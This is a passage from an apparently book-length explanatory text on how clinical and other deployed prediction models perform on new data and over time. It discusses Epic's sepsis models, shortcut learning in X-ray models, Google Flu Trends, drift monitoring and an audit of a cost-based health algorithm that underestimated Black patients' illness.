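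The pooled figure covers many admissions but only two organisations, since both of the other sites are at the University of Michigan, and hundreds of hospitals used the model. Patel and colleagues also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, in which case the true average would be lower than the pooled figure.

Epic's other prediction tools did not all lose as much. Patel and colleagues compared Epic's own AUROC figures with the pooled results of outside tests:

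| Epic tool | Outside studies | AUROC stated by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year or less | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, did about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures alone which of these tools would perform as reported.

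### Why the alerts came late

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 visits, and sepsis began within the next six hours in 550 of those. By that standard, 7.6% of the alerts were correct, and the model caught 14.7% of cases. Counting an alert as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any point in the visit or hospital stay raises the share of correct alerts to 31.4%.

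The gap between those two figures is largely due to timing. Half of the patients who had both sepsis and an alert got the alert after sepsis had begun, and Ostermayer and colleagues put the median warning time at zero minutes. They also compared the model with simulated random alerts. The model caught far more cases, but with either method about 98% of patients without an alert had no sepsis, because sepsis is rare.

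The model's inputs, which included antibiotic orders, probably explain part of the poor results. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so these orders predict sepsis well in past records, but an alert that depends on them arrives after the doctor has started to act. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely causes, along with Epic's use of a non-clinical label for sepsis, which was a proxy for the illness that doctors wanted to catch.

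Ostermayer and colleagues also offer the explanation that Houston's mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from the patients whose data Epic used for training. They may be right, but they did not compare the alert's accuracy between groups, so their data cannot confirm it.

### What Epic changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Version 1 was a logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results. Version 2 combines many decision trees, so the effect of one input can depend on the others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic selected version 2's 66 features from 900 candidate variables and trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure.

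Hospitals can also retrain version 2 on their own patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past hospital or emergency visits, so many small hospitals would need several years of records. Epic said that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The studies of version 1 therefore describe a product that was still in use while researchers were testing version 2.

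Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched to it. All four had retrained the model on local data. Because each system chose its own alert threshold, the researchers compared them using the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis patients at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
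|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, counting each visit once | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning time, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
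| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The researchers also ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and version 2 did better at every site. Version 1 had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, so at one site it scored much higher than in any study that Patel and colleagues pooled. The choice of patients probably explains some of that. The new study includes people who went home from the emergency department within hours, and the median visit at MetroHealth lasted about five hours. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained wrist below someone with sepsis, and each such pair raises the AUROC. The fair measure of Epic's improvement is the difference between the two versions on the same patients, which is smaller than the difference between 0.65 and 0.92.

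Unlike version 1, version 2 also performed well before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. When Wong and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before that first order, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median warning ahead of the order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

Each hospital still has to test the model itself, because a threshold that works at one may miss too many cases at another. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan and Oregon, where the study covered only large teaching hospitals, had the lowest AUROCs. Their patients stayed longer, had more complicated illnesses and more often developed sepsis after leaving the emergency department, when it is harder to predict.

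Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. At the study's threshold, the model gave a usable warning for 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were presumably already ill when they arrived, and doctors may have recognized this without a prediction.

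### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle and colleagues showed how much a model's accuracy can depend on what researchers count. They ran version 2 silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, then analysed the same scores in two ways. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays.

The usual method counts each patient once. Tuttle and colleagues took each patient's highest score, using the eight hours before sepsis began for those who developed it and the whole stay for everyone else. Measured this way, the AUROC was 0.86, and the model raised six false alerts for every correct one.

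The other method scores each prediction by whether sepsis begins within the next eight hours. With this method, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis on her fourth day in hospital. Her risk score is above the threshold at 20 hourly checks during the first two days, falls, and rises above it again for the last three checks before the sepsis begins. If researchers count patients, the model succeeded, because her score was high within the eight hours before onset, but if they count predictions, only three of the 23 high scores were correct. By then her nurse has had 20 false alarms and may have stopped responding.

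Counting patients also improves the model's results for people who never develop sepsis. In the Boston data, their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those who did, so they had little time to trigger a false alert.

Wong and colleagues also reported results for both methods. Their AUROCs for single predictions over the next 12 hours were 0.75 to 0.85, well above 0.62. Several differences could account for this. Their hospitals had retrained the model, and they measured organ failure with a more detailed scale. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Scores and the risk of sepsis are both highest soon after arrival, so pooling all the hours raises the AUROC when the model scores new arrivals higher than patients on their fifth day. Averaging the hourly AUROCs removes this effect.

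The right method depends on how the hospital uses the score. Counting patients makes sense if a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of her stay, but the number of correct alerts matters more if a high score interrupts a nurse who is expected to act immediately.

The difference also affects a common remedy for too many alerts, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, although the share of correct alerts stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alerts, and the muting that follows can hide the alert that matters. Hospital staff may therefore have to choose between getting too many alerts and missing useful ones.

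### X-ray models that learned the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

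About a third of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's. A network could therefore score well by identifying which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues ranked the images by hospital alone and got an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time.

Neither result proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital an image came from to predict disease. To test this, Zech and colleagues built training sets from the same two hospitals. In some, pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and in others it was ten times as common at one as at the other. With equal rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two training hospitals. With unequal rates, it did better on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.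 Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so the network must have used it.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers trained models on images of infected patients from some collections and images of uninfected patients from others. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this a nearly ideal situation for models to learn shortcuts. They found that models trained on such data seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals.

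*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes how researchers used explanation tools and image-generating networks to look for the cause of the failure. The explanation tools marked the parts of an X-ray that most affected a prediction. These included the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the letters that technicians place beside the body to show left and right. The image-generating networks altered X-rays of uninfected patients to resemble those of infected ones, so that the researchers could see which features changed. Some of the changes were in the same letters, which have nothing to do with the disease.

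DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital is not enough to rule out a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there. If every hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model that recognises portable machines will do well at all of them but fail on patients with early disease who can walk to the X-ray room.

Researchers can look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that can respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate infected from uninfected patients, sharpness is a shortcut in that collection. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections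 assembled by medical professionals. The method finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to build a network for.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. It did about as well as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed its use at 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses had previously sent photographs to an eye specialist, and patients could wait weeks for the result. The system was meant to give an answer during the visit.

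Google designed its eye-screening system to reject any photograph too poor to judge reliably, and it rejected about a fifth of the first 1,800 or so. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken, so pupils stayed small and the pictures came out dim. Nurses were screening many patients a day and had little time to retake them. Some could see from a rejected photograph that the eye looked healthy, but the study's rules required them to refer the patient to a specialist anyway, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the system had to upload each image before assessing it. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

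Rejecting poor photographs keeps the model's accuracy high because the model skips the hard predictions, but the score then leaves out the patients it rejected, much as the sepsis results leave out patients without an early blood count. A clinic considering such a tool needs to know what share of its own patients will get an answer, and a test on stored photographs can show this only if they come from rooms and cameras like its own. Beede and colleagues studied how clinics worked with the model, not its diagnostic accuracy, so their findings do not show how often it was wrong about the photographs it accepted.

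### Results from 2026 on both sides

Patients can get dangerously cold during surgery, and many researchers have built models to predict who will. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* systematic review of 28 studies and 60,796 patients. The pooled C-index, equivalent to the AUROC for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.84 in internal tests and 0.76 in external ones. Specificity in the external tests was between 58% and 75%. At 58%, a model would flag 42 of every 100 patients who would have stayed warm.

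Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, attributes the drop to models fitting their home hospitals too closely. That is plausible, but the two figures are averages that may come from different sets of studies, so the drop could partly reflect which models got an external test. The figures' confidence intervals also overlap slightly.

Some of the models had a problem unrelated to changing hospitals. They used information from the operation itself, such as its total length, to predict something that happens during it. Nobody knows the length when the patient arrives in the operating theatre, so a model that uses it can do well on past records and still be useless to an anaesthetist deciding whom to warm in advance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for preoperative prediction*, avoided this by using only measurements available before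 surgery, 20 in all, though they built their model from just 460 cases.

Delirium is a sudden state of confusion that affects many older hospital patients and that staff often miss. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, described a model at Mount Sinai Hospital that alerts a trained team to assess patients at high risk of delirium. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, reports that a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, used the model without retraining. Its AUROC there was only slightly lower, at 0.91 compared with 0.94 at the original hospital, even though Morningside's patients were older and differed in race and dementia rates.

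Other delirium models' scores have fallen further. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* lists two whose scores fell on outside data, one from 0.916 to 0.721 and the other from 0.793 to 0.701. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes a third, whose score fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

The two Mount Sinai hospitals belong to the same organisation, which may have made the delirium model easier to transfer if their staff keep notes in similar ways. But common ownership doesn't guarantee consistent results, as the performance of Epic's first sepsis model varied widely within a single network. The delirium result shows that a model can keep working after a real change in patients, but not that this one would work in another city.

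Only about 26% of the patients the model flagged at Morningside had delirium. That was higher than the 19% at the original hospital, although the AUROC was lower at Morningside. A difference in how common delirium was, or in the threshold for flagging patients, could explain this.

### How doctors' decisions define a case

Specialists cannot review hundreds of thousands of records, so researchers use a computer rule to identify who had sepsis. The rules differ between studies. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as infected if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, and as septic if a score covering several organs then rose by two points. Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter score for organ failure. AUROCs from different studies may therefore refer to partly different groups of patients.

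Both rules depend on what doctors did. If nobody suspected an infection and the patient never had antibiotics, she is counted as not having sepsis, and an alert that correctly identified her illness is counted as false. The model's alerts can also affect its measured accuracy, because an alert may lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make the patient a recorded case.

Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found that sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch to version 2. This suggests that the switch did not add to the effect, but all four systems had already been using version 1's alerts, so the earlier rates could include it too.

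The problem is worse in the delirium study. After the model went live at Morningside, the monthly share of patients diagnosed with delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. A team examines the patients the model flags, and examined patients are more likely to be diagnosed. Some of the extra diagnoses were surely real cases that staff would otherwise have missed. But if staff examine unflagged patients less carefully, any delirium they miss in those patients counts as a correct prediction, which makes the model look more accurate.

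### From good ranking to better care

Most of these studies report the AUROC, which does not measure calibration. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* reviewed 29 delirium studies and found that they reported calibration less consistently than AUROC. Almost none of the hypothermia studies formally tested calibration, and Patel and colleagues could not pool calibration results for Epic's tools because most studies had left them out.

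If an illness is rarer at a new hospital, a model can rank patients as well as before and still overstate everyone's risk. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 30% may then treat people whose actual risk is far lower, and it would need to compare the predictions with its own patients' outcomes to notice.

A well-calibrated model may still not help patients. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess how the timing of alerts affected patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Mount Sinai Deploys AI Model to Improve Delirium Detection* reports that monthly detection at the original Mount Sinai hospital rose from 4.4% to 17.2% and that the patients identified got lower doses of sedatives. The Morningside study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications. Its comparison of patients before and after the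 launch is a weak test because the earlier group was older, with a median age of 78 compared with about 76.

A randomised trial can separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Narcity's *Delirium is often missed by health providers* reports that 13 Ontario hospitals are using such a trial to test a calculator that estimates each patient's risk of delirium. Staff can then give high-risk patients priority for help with meals, movement and sleep. Jacques Lee, a delirium researcher outside the trial, told Narcity that overcrowding and staff shortages often get in the way of this basic care, and that hospitals would have to fix those problems for the tool to improve outcomes.

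## Deployed models followed over time

Most of the hospital tests in the last chapter covered a single period. Researchers have followed a smaller number of models for years, and one of the best documented is a system that estimated flu levels.

### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers send in counts, and the figures come out after a delay of one to two weeks. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends to estimate the same share from its users' searches, without the delay.

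*Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 account from inside Google by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, describes the method. The program took about 50 million search terms and calculated each term's fraction of each week's searches. It picked the small set of terms whose history best matched the CDC's figures, added up their fractions, and fitted a straight line from that total to the share of doctor visits. The 2008 model used 45 terms. Because it added them all together, a surge in any one term pushed up the estimate.

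Google Flu Trends missed the first US wave of the 2009 H1N1 swine flu pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) describe how Google built a new version that September with data from the start of the pandemic. The new version estimated the second wave better. Copeland and colleagues put the average weekly error from the launch to the autumn of 2012 at 0.30 percentage points. But for the week starting 13 January 2013, the model estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. It also placed the season's peak three weeks late.

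The overestimates had started earlier. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the first week of 2012 the model's estimate was 64% too high, at 2.86% against the CDC's 1.74%. That error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with six the following winter.

They also compared Flu Trends with a forecast that ignored searches and used only the time of year and CDC figures at least two weeks old. The forecast's average error was 0.311 points, against 0.486 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information that Google's model used badly. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, later found that an even simpler rule, which repeats the most recent week's figure,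 also beat Flu Trends.

### Competing explanations for the flu errors

Google attributed the error to news coverage, which Copeland and colleagues argue led healthy people to search for flu. They had seen a small case of this in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's search terms and searches for it rose immediately. The system removed sudden spikes, which usually last three to seven days, but it could not correct for a surge that lasted all season.

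In a follow-up paper, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), Lazer and his colleagues call the evidence for this "tenuous". They doubt that the 2012–13 coverage was heavier than that of bird flu in 2005–06 or swine flu in 2009. The 2012–13 coverage also cannot explain overestimates that began in 2011.

They suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google announced in June 2011 that it was suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever or cough. Both changes could lead more people to look up flu treatments, or how to tell flu from a cold, and such searches closely tracked the model's errors. The timing fits, but the evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used.

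Overfitting is another possible explanation. Google had matched 50 million terms to only 1,152 CDC data points. If one irrelevant term in a million fitted the past data by luck as well as the chosen terms did, there would be 50 of them, enough to fill the whole list. The developers did have to remove terms about high school basketball, which is played in winter, when flu is also in season. Lazer and colleagues called the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which would explain why it missed a pandemic that arrived out of season. Overfitting explains the later errors less well, because chance matches should produce both overestimates and underestimates, and the model's later estimates were almost always too high.

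A table in Google's account allows a rough breakdown of the error in the worst week, when the model estimated 10.56%. Refitting the same model to data up to 2012 would have lowered the estimate to 8.21%, and a regression method that gives each search term its own weight would have lowered it to 5.82%. About two-fifths of the 6.04-point error therefore came from not updating the model since 2009, another two-fifths from its simple design, and a fifth from something neither change fixed. Google's engineers tried the new method after seeing that season's data, so the comparison probably overstates its benefit.

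Google adopted the new method for the 2013–14 season and also dampened the effect of surges in news coverage. Estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. Google changed the model again in 2014 and ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) partly defend the system. The CDC's first figure for a week is an estimate, because some clinics report late. Outside 2012–13, the squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, which come out about a week after the Flu Trends estimates. Kandula and Shaman then used the previous weeks' estimates and CDC figures to correct each Flu Trends estimate. This reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and brought it below that of the CDC's first figures.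 A weekly correction like this could have prevented the worst failure, whatever its cause.

### Sepsis alerts in the first COVID-19 wave

Google could check its flu estimates against an official figure every week, but a hospital with a sepsis model often has little more than a count of alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, which did poorly in outside tests, at four health systems around the time of each system's first COVID-19 case.

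| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which meant many of their healthier patients were missing. Removing 3,525 patients who never set off an alert would raise the share with an alert from 9% to 14%, but the number of daily alerts would stay at 953. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who scored higher than the usual mix. Those patients may have been sicker, or the model may have been reacting to COVID-19 in a way that didn't help staff, whose sepsis procedures mostly assume a bacterial infection. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

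### Do models age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for a general pattern by testing four common types of model on 32 datasets, or 128 pairs. The models predicted flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's price of 11 stocks, patients' waiting times at four clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. In each of 20,000 trials, the researchers picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and measured the error some number of days later. They then divided that error by the error at the time of training. In 91% of the pairs, the model got worse with age.

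Some models hardly got worse over time. A simple linear model predicted Basel's weather as well after several years as when it was new, while a neural network trained on the same data did well for about a year and then got rapidly worse. A model for one of the clinics also kept its accuracy for years, although the clinic's data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers.

Vela and colleagues go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. A trained model is a fixed rule, so if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes stayed the same, its expected error would too. The Basel result supports the narrower claim that the size of a visible drift is a poor guide to how much a model will degrade, since the same weather made one model fail and did not harm another.

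The 91% figure should also be read with caution. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and airports in one country share airlines and storms, so the datasets are far from independent. The researchers included only model-dataset pairs in which the model fitted well at the start, which makes a later decline more likely. They also excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so the figure doesn't cover crises such as a pandemic.

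The ratio of two squared errors can also mislead. Suppose one model's typical error in predicting flight delays grows from 2 minutes to 4, and another's grows from 20 minutes to 28. The ratio is 4 for the first model and about 2 for the second, although the second model's error grew by four times as many minutes.

Medical models can become much less accurate over time. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), the technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, used public hospital records to build sepsis models resembling those of Epic and another company, Dascena. Some of them deteriorated, and in the worst case, the AUROC of a neural network that used Epic's inputs fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, which is close to guessing. Because this model was a replica, its decline is only indirect evidence about Epic's own product.

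### How drift monitoring works

A monitoring program compares a reference batch of cases, from a period when the model did well, with a current batch, such as this week's patients. It usually starts with the inputs, because they are available immediately. For a numerical input such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the two batches in the share of cases below any one value. Suppose 40% of the reference patients were under 60 and 55% of this week's patients are. If no other age gives a wider gap, the test statistic is 0.15.

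The program raises an alarm when the gap is wider than chance would usually produce. At the usual 5% threshold, the gap must exceed about 24 percentage points with 64 cases in each batch, and about 0.6 points with 100,000. Small batches therefore miss real changes, and very large ones set off alarms over trivial differences. A program that tests 100 columns at this threshold will also raise about five false alarms a week when nothing has changed.

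In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried three free monitoring tools on aerial photographs. They trained three networks on one collection and tested them on another, where accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. The tools generally caught the change more often as the batch grew from 16 images to 64. With only 16 images, one tool's test still did well, while a test from another tool caught few changes. Methods that judged one image at a time separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately well, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Teams need to try a tool on the kinds of change they expect before relying on it.

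The program can run the same tests on the model's outputs, such as its risk scores or the share of patients it flags. Tests on this single column give fewer false alarms than tests on many inputs, and they are not triggered by input changes that barely affect the predictions. They could detect a change like the rise in sepsis alerts from 9% to 21% of patients.

Measuring accuracy requires comparing predictions with outcomes, and outcomes can take months to appear. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of card fraud that is discovered when a customer disputes a charge, and loans that default long after approval. If the imaginary hospital's model starts to fail on 1 March, the errors in its predictions of returns within 30 days will not show until about the end of the month.

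Google had the outcomes for its flu estimates within two weeks but evaluated the model after each flu season. A weekly tally of errors would have shown the problem sooner. The model overestimated in all but eight of 108 weeks, so at least one unbroken run of overestimates lasted 12 weeks or more. If a model's errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that it overestimates in every one of any given 12 weeks is about 1 in 4,000.

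### Why an input alarm does not show whether accuracy fell

Leest and colleagues illustrate the problem with a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. One of the strongest predictors is how much each person has listened recently. If recorded listening drops sharply, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or the program that matches subscribers to their listening records may have failed for some of them and filled in zeros, in which case they will cancel at the usual rate. The monitoring program would report the same drop either way, but the first cause may require a new model and the second a repair to the data.

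The researchers simulated both causes and tried two ways of estimating the model's performance without new outcomes. Importance weighting, the reweighting of old cases described earlier, assumes the mix of people has changed. Optimal transport matches new records to old ones with known outcomes and keeps those outcomes. It assumes that only the way data are recorded has changed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught.

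| Cause of the drop | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed would have been more accurate than using either method.

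Leest and colleagues recommend that teams log events inside the data pipeline, such as which subscribers failed to match. A team can then apply the same fault to old records with known outcomes and measure the damage directly. In the researchers' tests, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. However, the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, and a team can reproduce only the faults it can find in its logs.

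Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If an image classifier gives its answers for three images well-calibrated probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it should get 80% of such images right on average. Neural networks are usually overconfident, so the team first adjusts the probabilities on old images until the average confidence matches the known accuracy. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) make this adjustment separately for each category, because networks tend to be too sure of common categories and not sure enough of rare ones. They tested the method in 6,572 settings and report that it cut the error of the estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with earlier methods.

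They focus on changes in how images are taken, such as a hospital using different scanner settings. Like other checks that use only inputs and predictions, the method cannot detect a pure concept shift.

### Recalibrating, retraining and withdrawing a model

Recalibration is the easiest fix. If 30% of the applicants a lender's model scored at 20% last year defaulted, the lender can change future scores of 20% to 30%. This can correct for an outcome becoming more common, but it barely changes the ranking of applicants, so it cannot help if the model now ranks the wrong people as riskiest.

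Retraining can change the ranking. Google's figures suggest that refitting the flu model would have removed about two-fifths of its worst error. Santillana (2014) proposed an alternative that chooses its search terms automatically and updates itself every week as new CDC data arrive. But frequent updates rely on recent data, and a short training period can make a model less stable. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a year, its error varied more with the seasons and reached higher peaks. They also note that automatic retraining can fail unpredictably, which is one reason healthcare has mostly avoided it. And if the errors come from a broken data feed, retraining fits the model to the faulty data.

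Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared several policies for maintaining a model, using 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and followed it each year to 2018. One policy did nothing, another recalibrated every year, and another retrained every year on the previous three years. The others acted only on an alarm, mostly recalibrating after a moderate change and retraining after a severe one. The best-balanced alarm policy they found was more stable than yearly retraining and cost about 73% less, but had a slightly lower AUROC.

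The saving depends on their assumption that retraining costs five times as much as recalibrating. They also chose the policy using the same nine years on which they report its results, so a lender choosing a policy in advance should expect a smaller saving.

Their measure of stability is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. It counts a model as perfectly stable if its AUROC stays at 0.65 every year with constant calibration, but not if its AUROC improves from 0.70 to 0.80. It suits a lender that wants predictable performance, but is little help in choosing the model that leads to better loans.

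More seriously, their alarm rule triggers no response in a year when the inputs have barely moved, even if the outcomes show that calibration has become poor. The lender would therefore not respond to a pure concept shift, despite having evidence of it. Letting poor calibration trigger a review on its own would be safer. Even that check would run late, since many loans issued in one year have neither defaulted nor been repaid by the start of the next.

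Recalibration and retraining can also lower the scores of patients who stayed well because nurses phoned them, since predictions can change the outcomes they predict. Flu Trends was an easier case because its estimates had little effect on how many people went to the doctor with a fever. A hospital can measure the model's accuracy more cleanly by checking it on a small random group of patients whom nurses don't call, but this withholds help from some people who may need it.

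The last option is to switch the model off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said they were getting too many. The university could make this decision without knowing whether accuracy had fallen, since even correct alerts can overwhelm an understaffed ward. The alert study did not measure how patients fared during the pause.

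Whether to withdraw a model depends on what would replace it. The obvious substitute for Flu Trends was a forecast from past CDC figures, which had been more accurate than Flu Trends before Google revised the model in 2013. For the following season, Lazer and colleagues found an average error of 0.211 points for the revised Flu Trends and 0.233 for the forecast, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.085, so Flu Trends was probably still worth keeping as one input among several.

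## The audit of a health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Tracking a model's errors over time cannot reveal that its target was poorly chosen. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. They could check its target because they had both its scores and the patients' health records. The algorithm predicted medical costs accurately for both Black and White patients, but it underestimated how ill the Black patients were.

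### How the hospital used the score

Care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm in the study uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs do not include race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who received background information and considered whether to enrol them.

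The researchers studied all primary care patients covered by certain insurance contracts at a large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data cover 11,929 Black and 88,080 White patient-years. Everyone had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the results.

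### Sicker at the same score

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A fair score for medical need would rate equally ill people alike, so the two averages would have been similar.

A count of conditions includes only those that doctors have diagnosed, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was higher by 5.7 mmHg, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for HbA1c.

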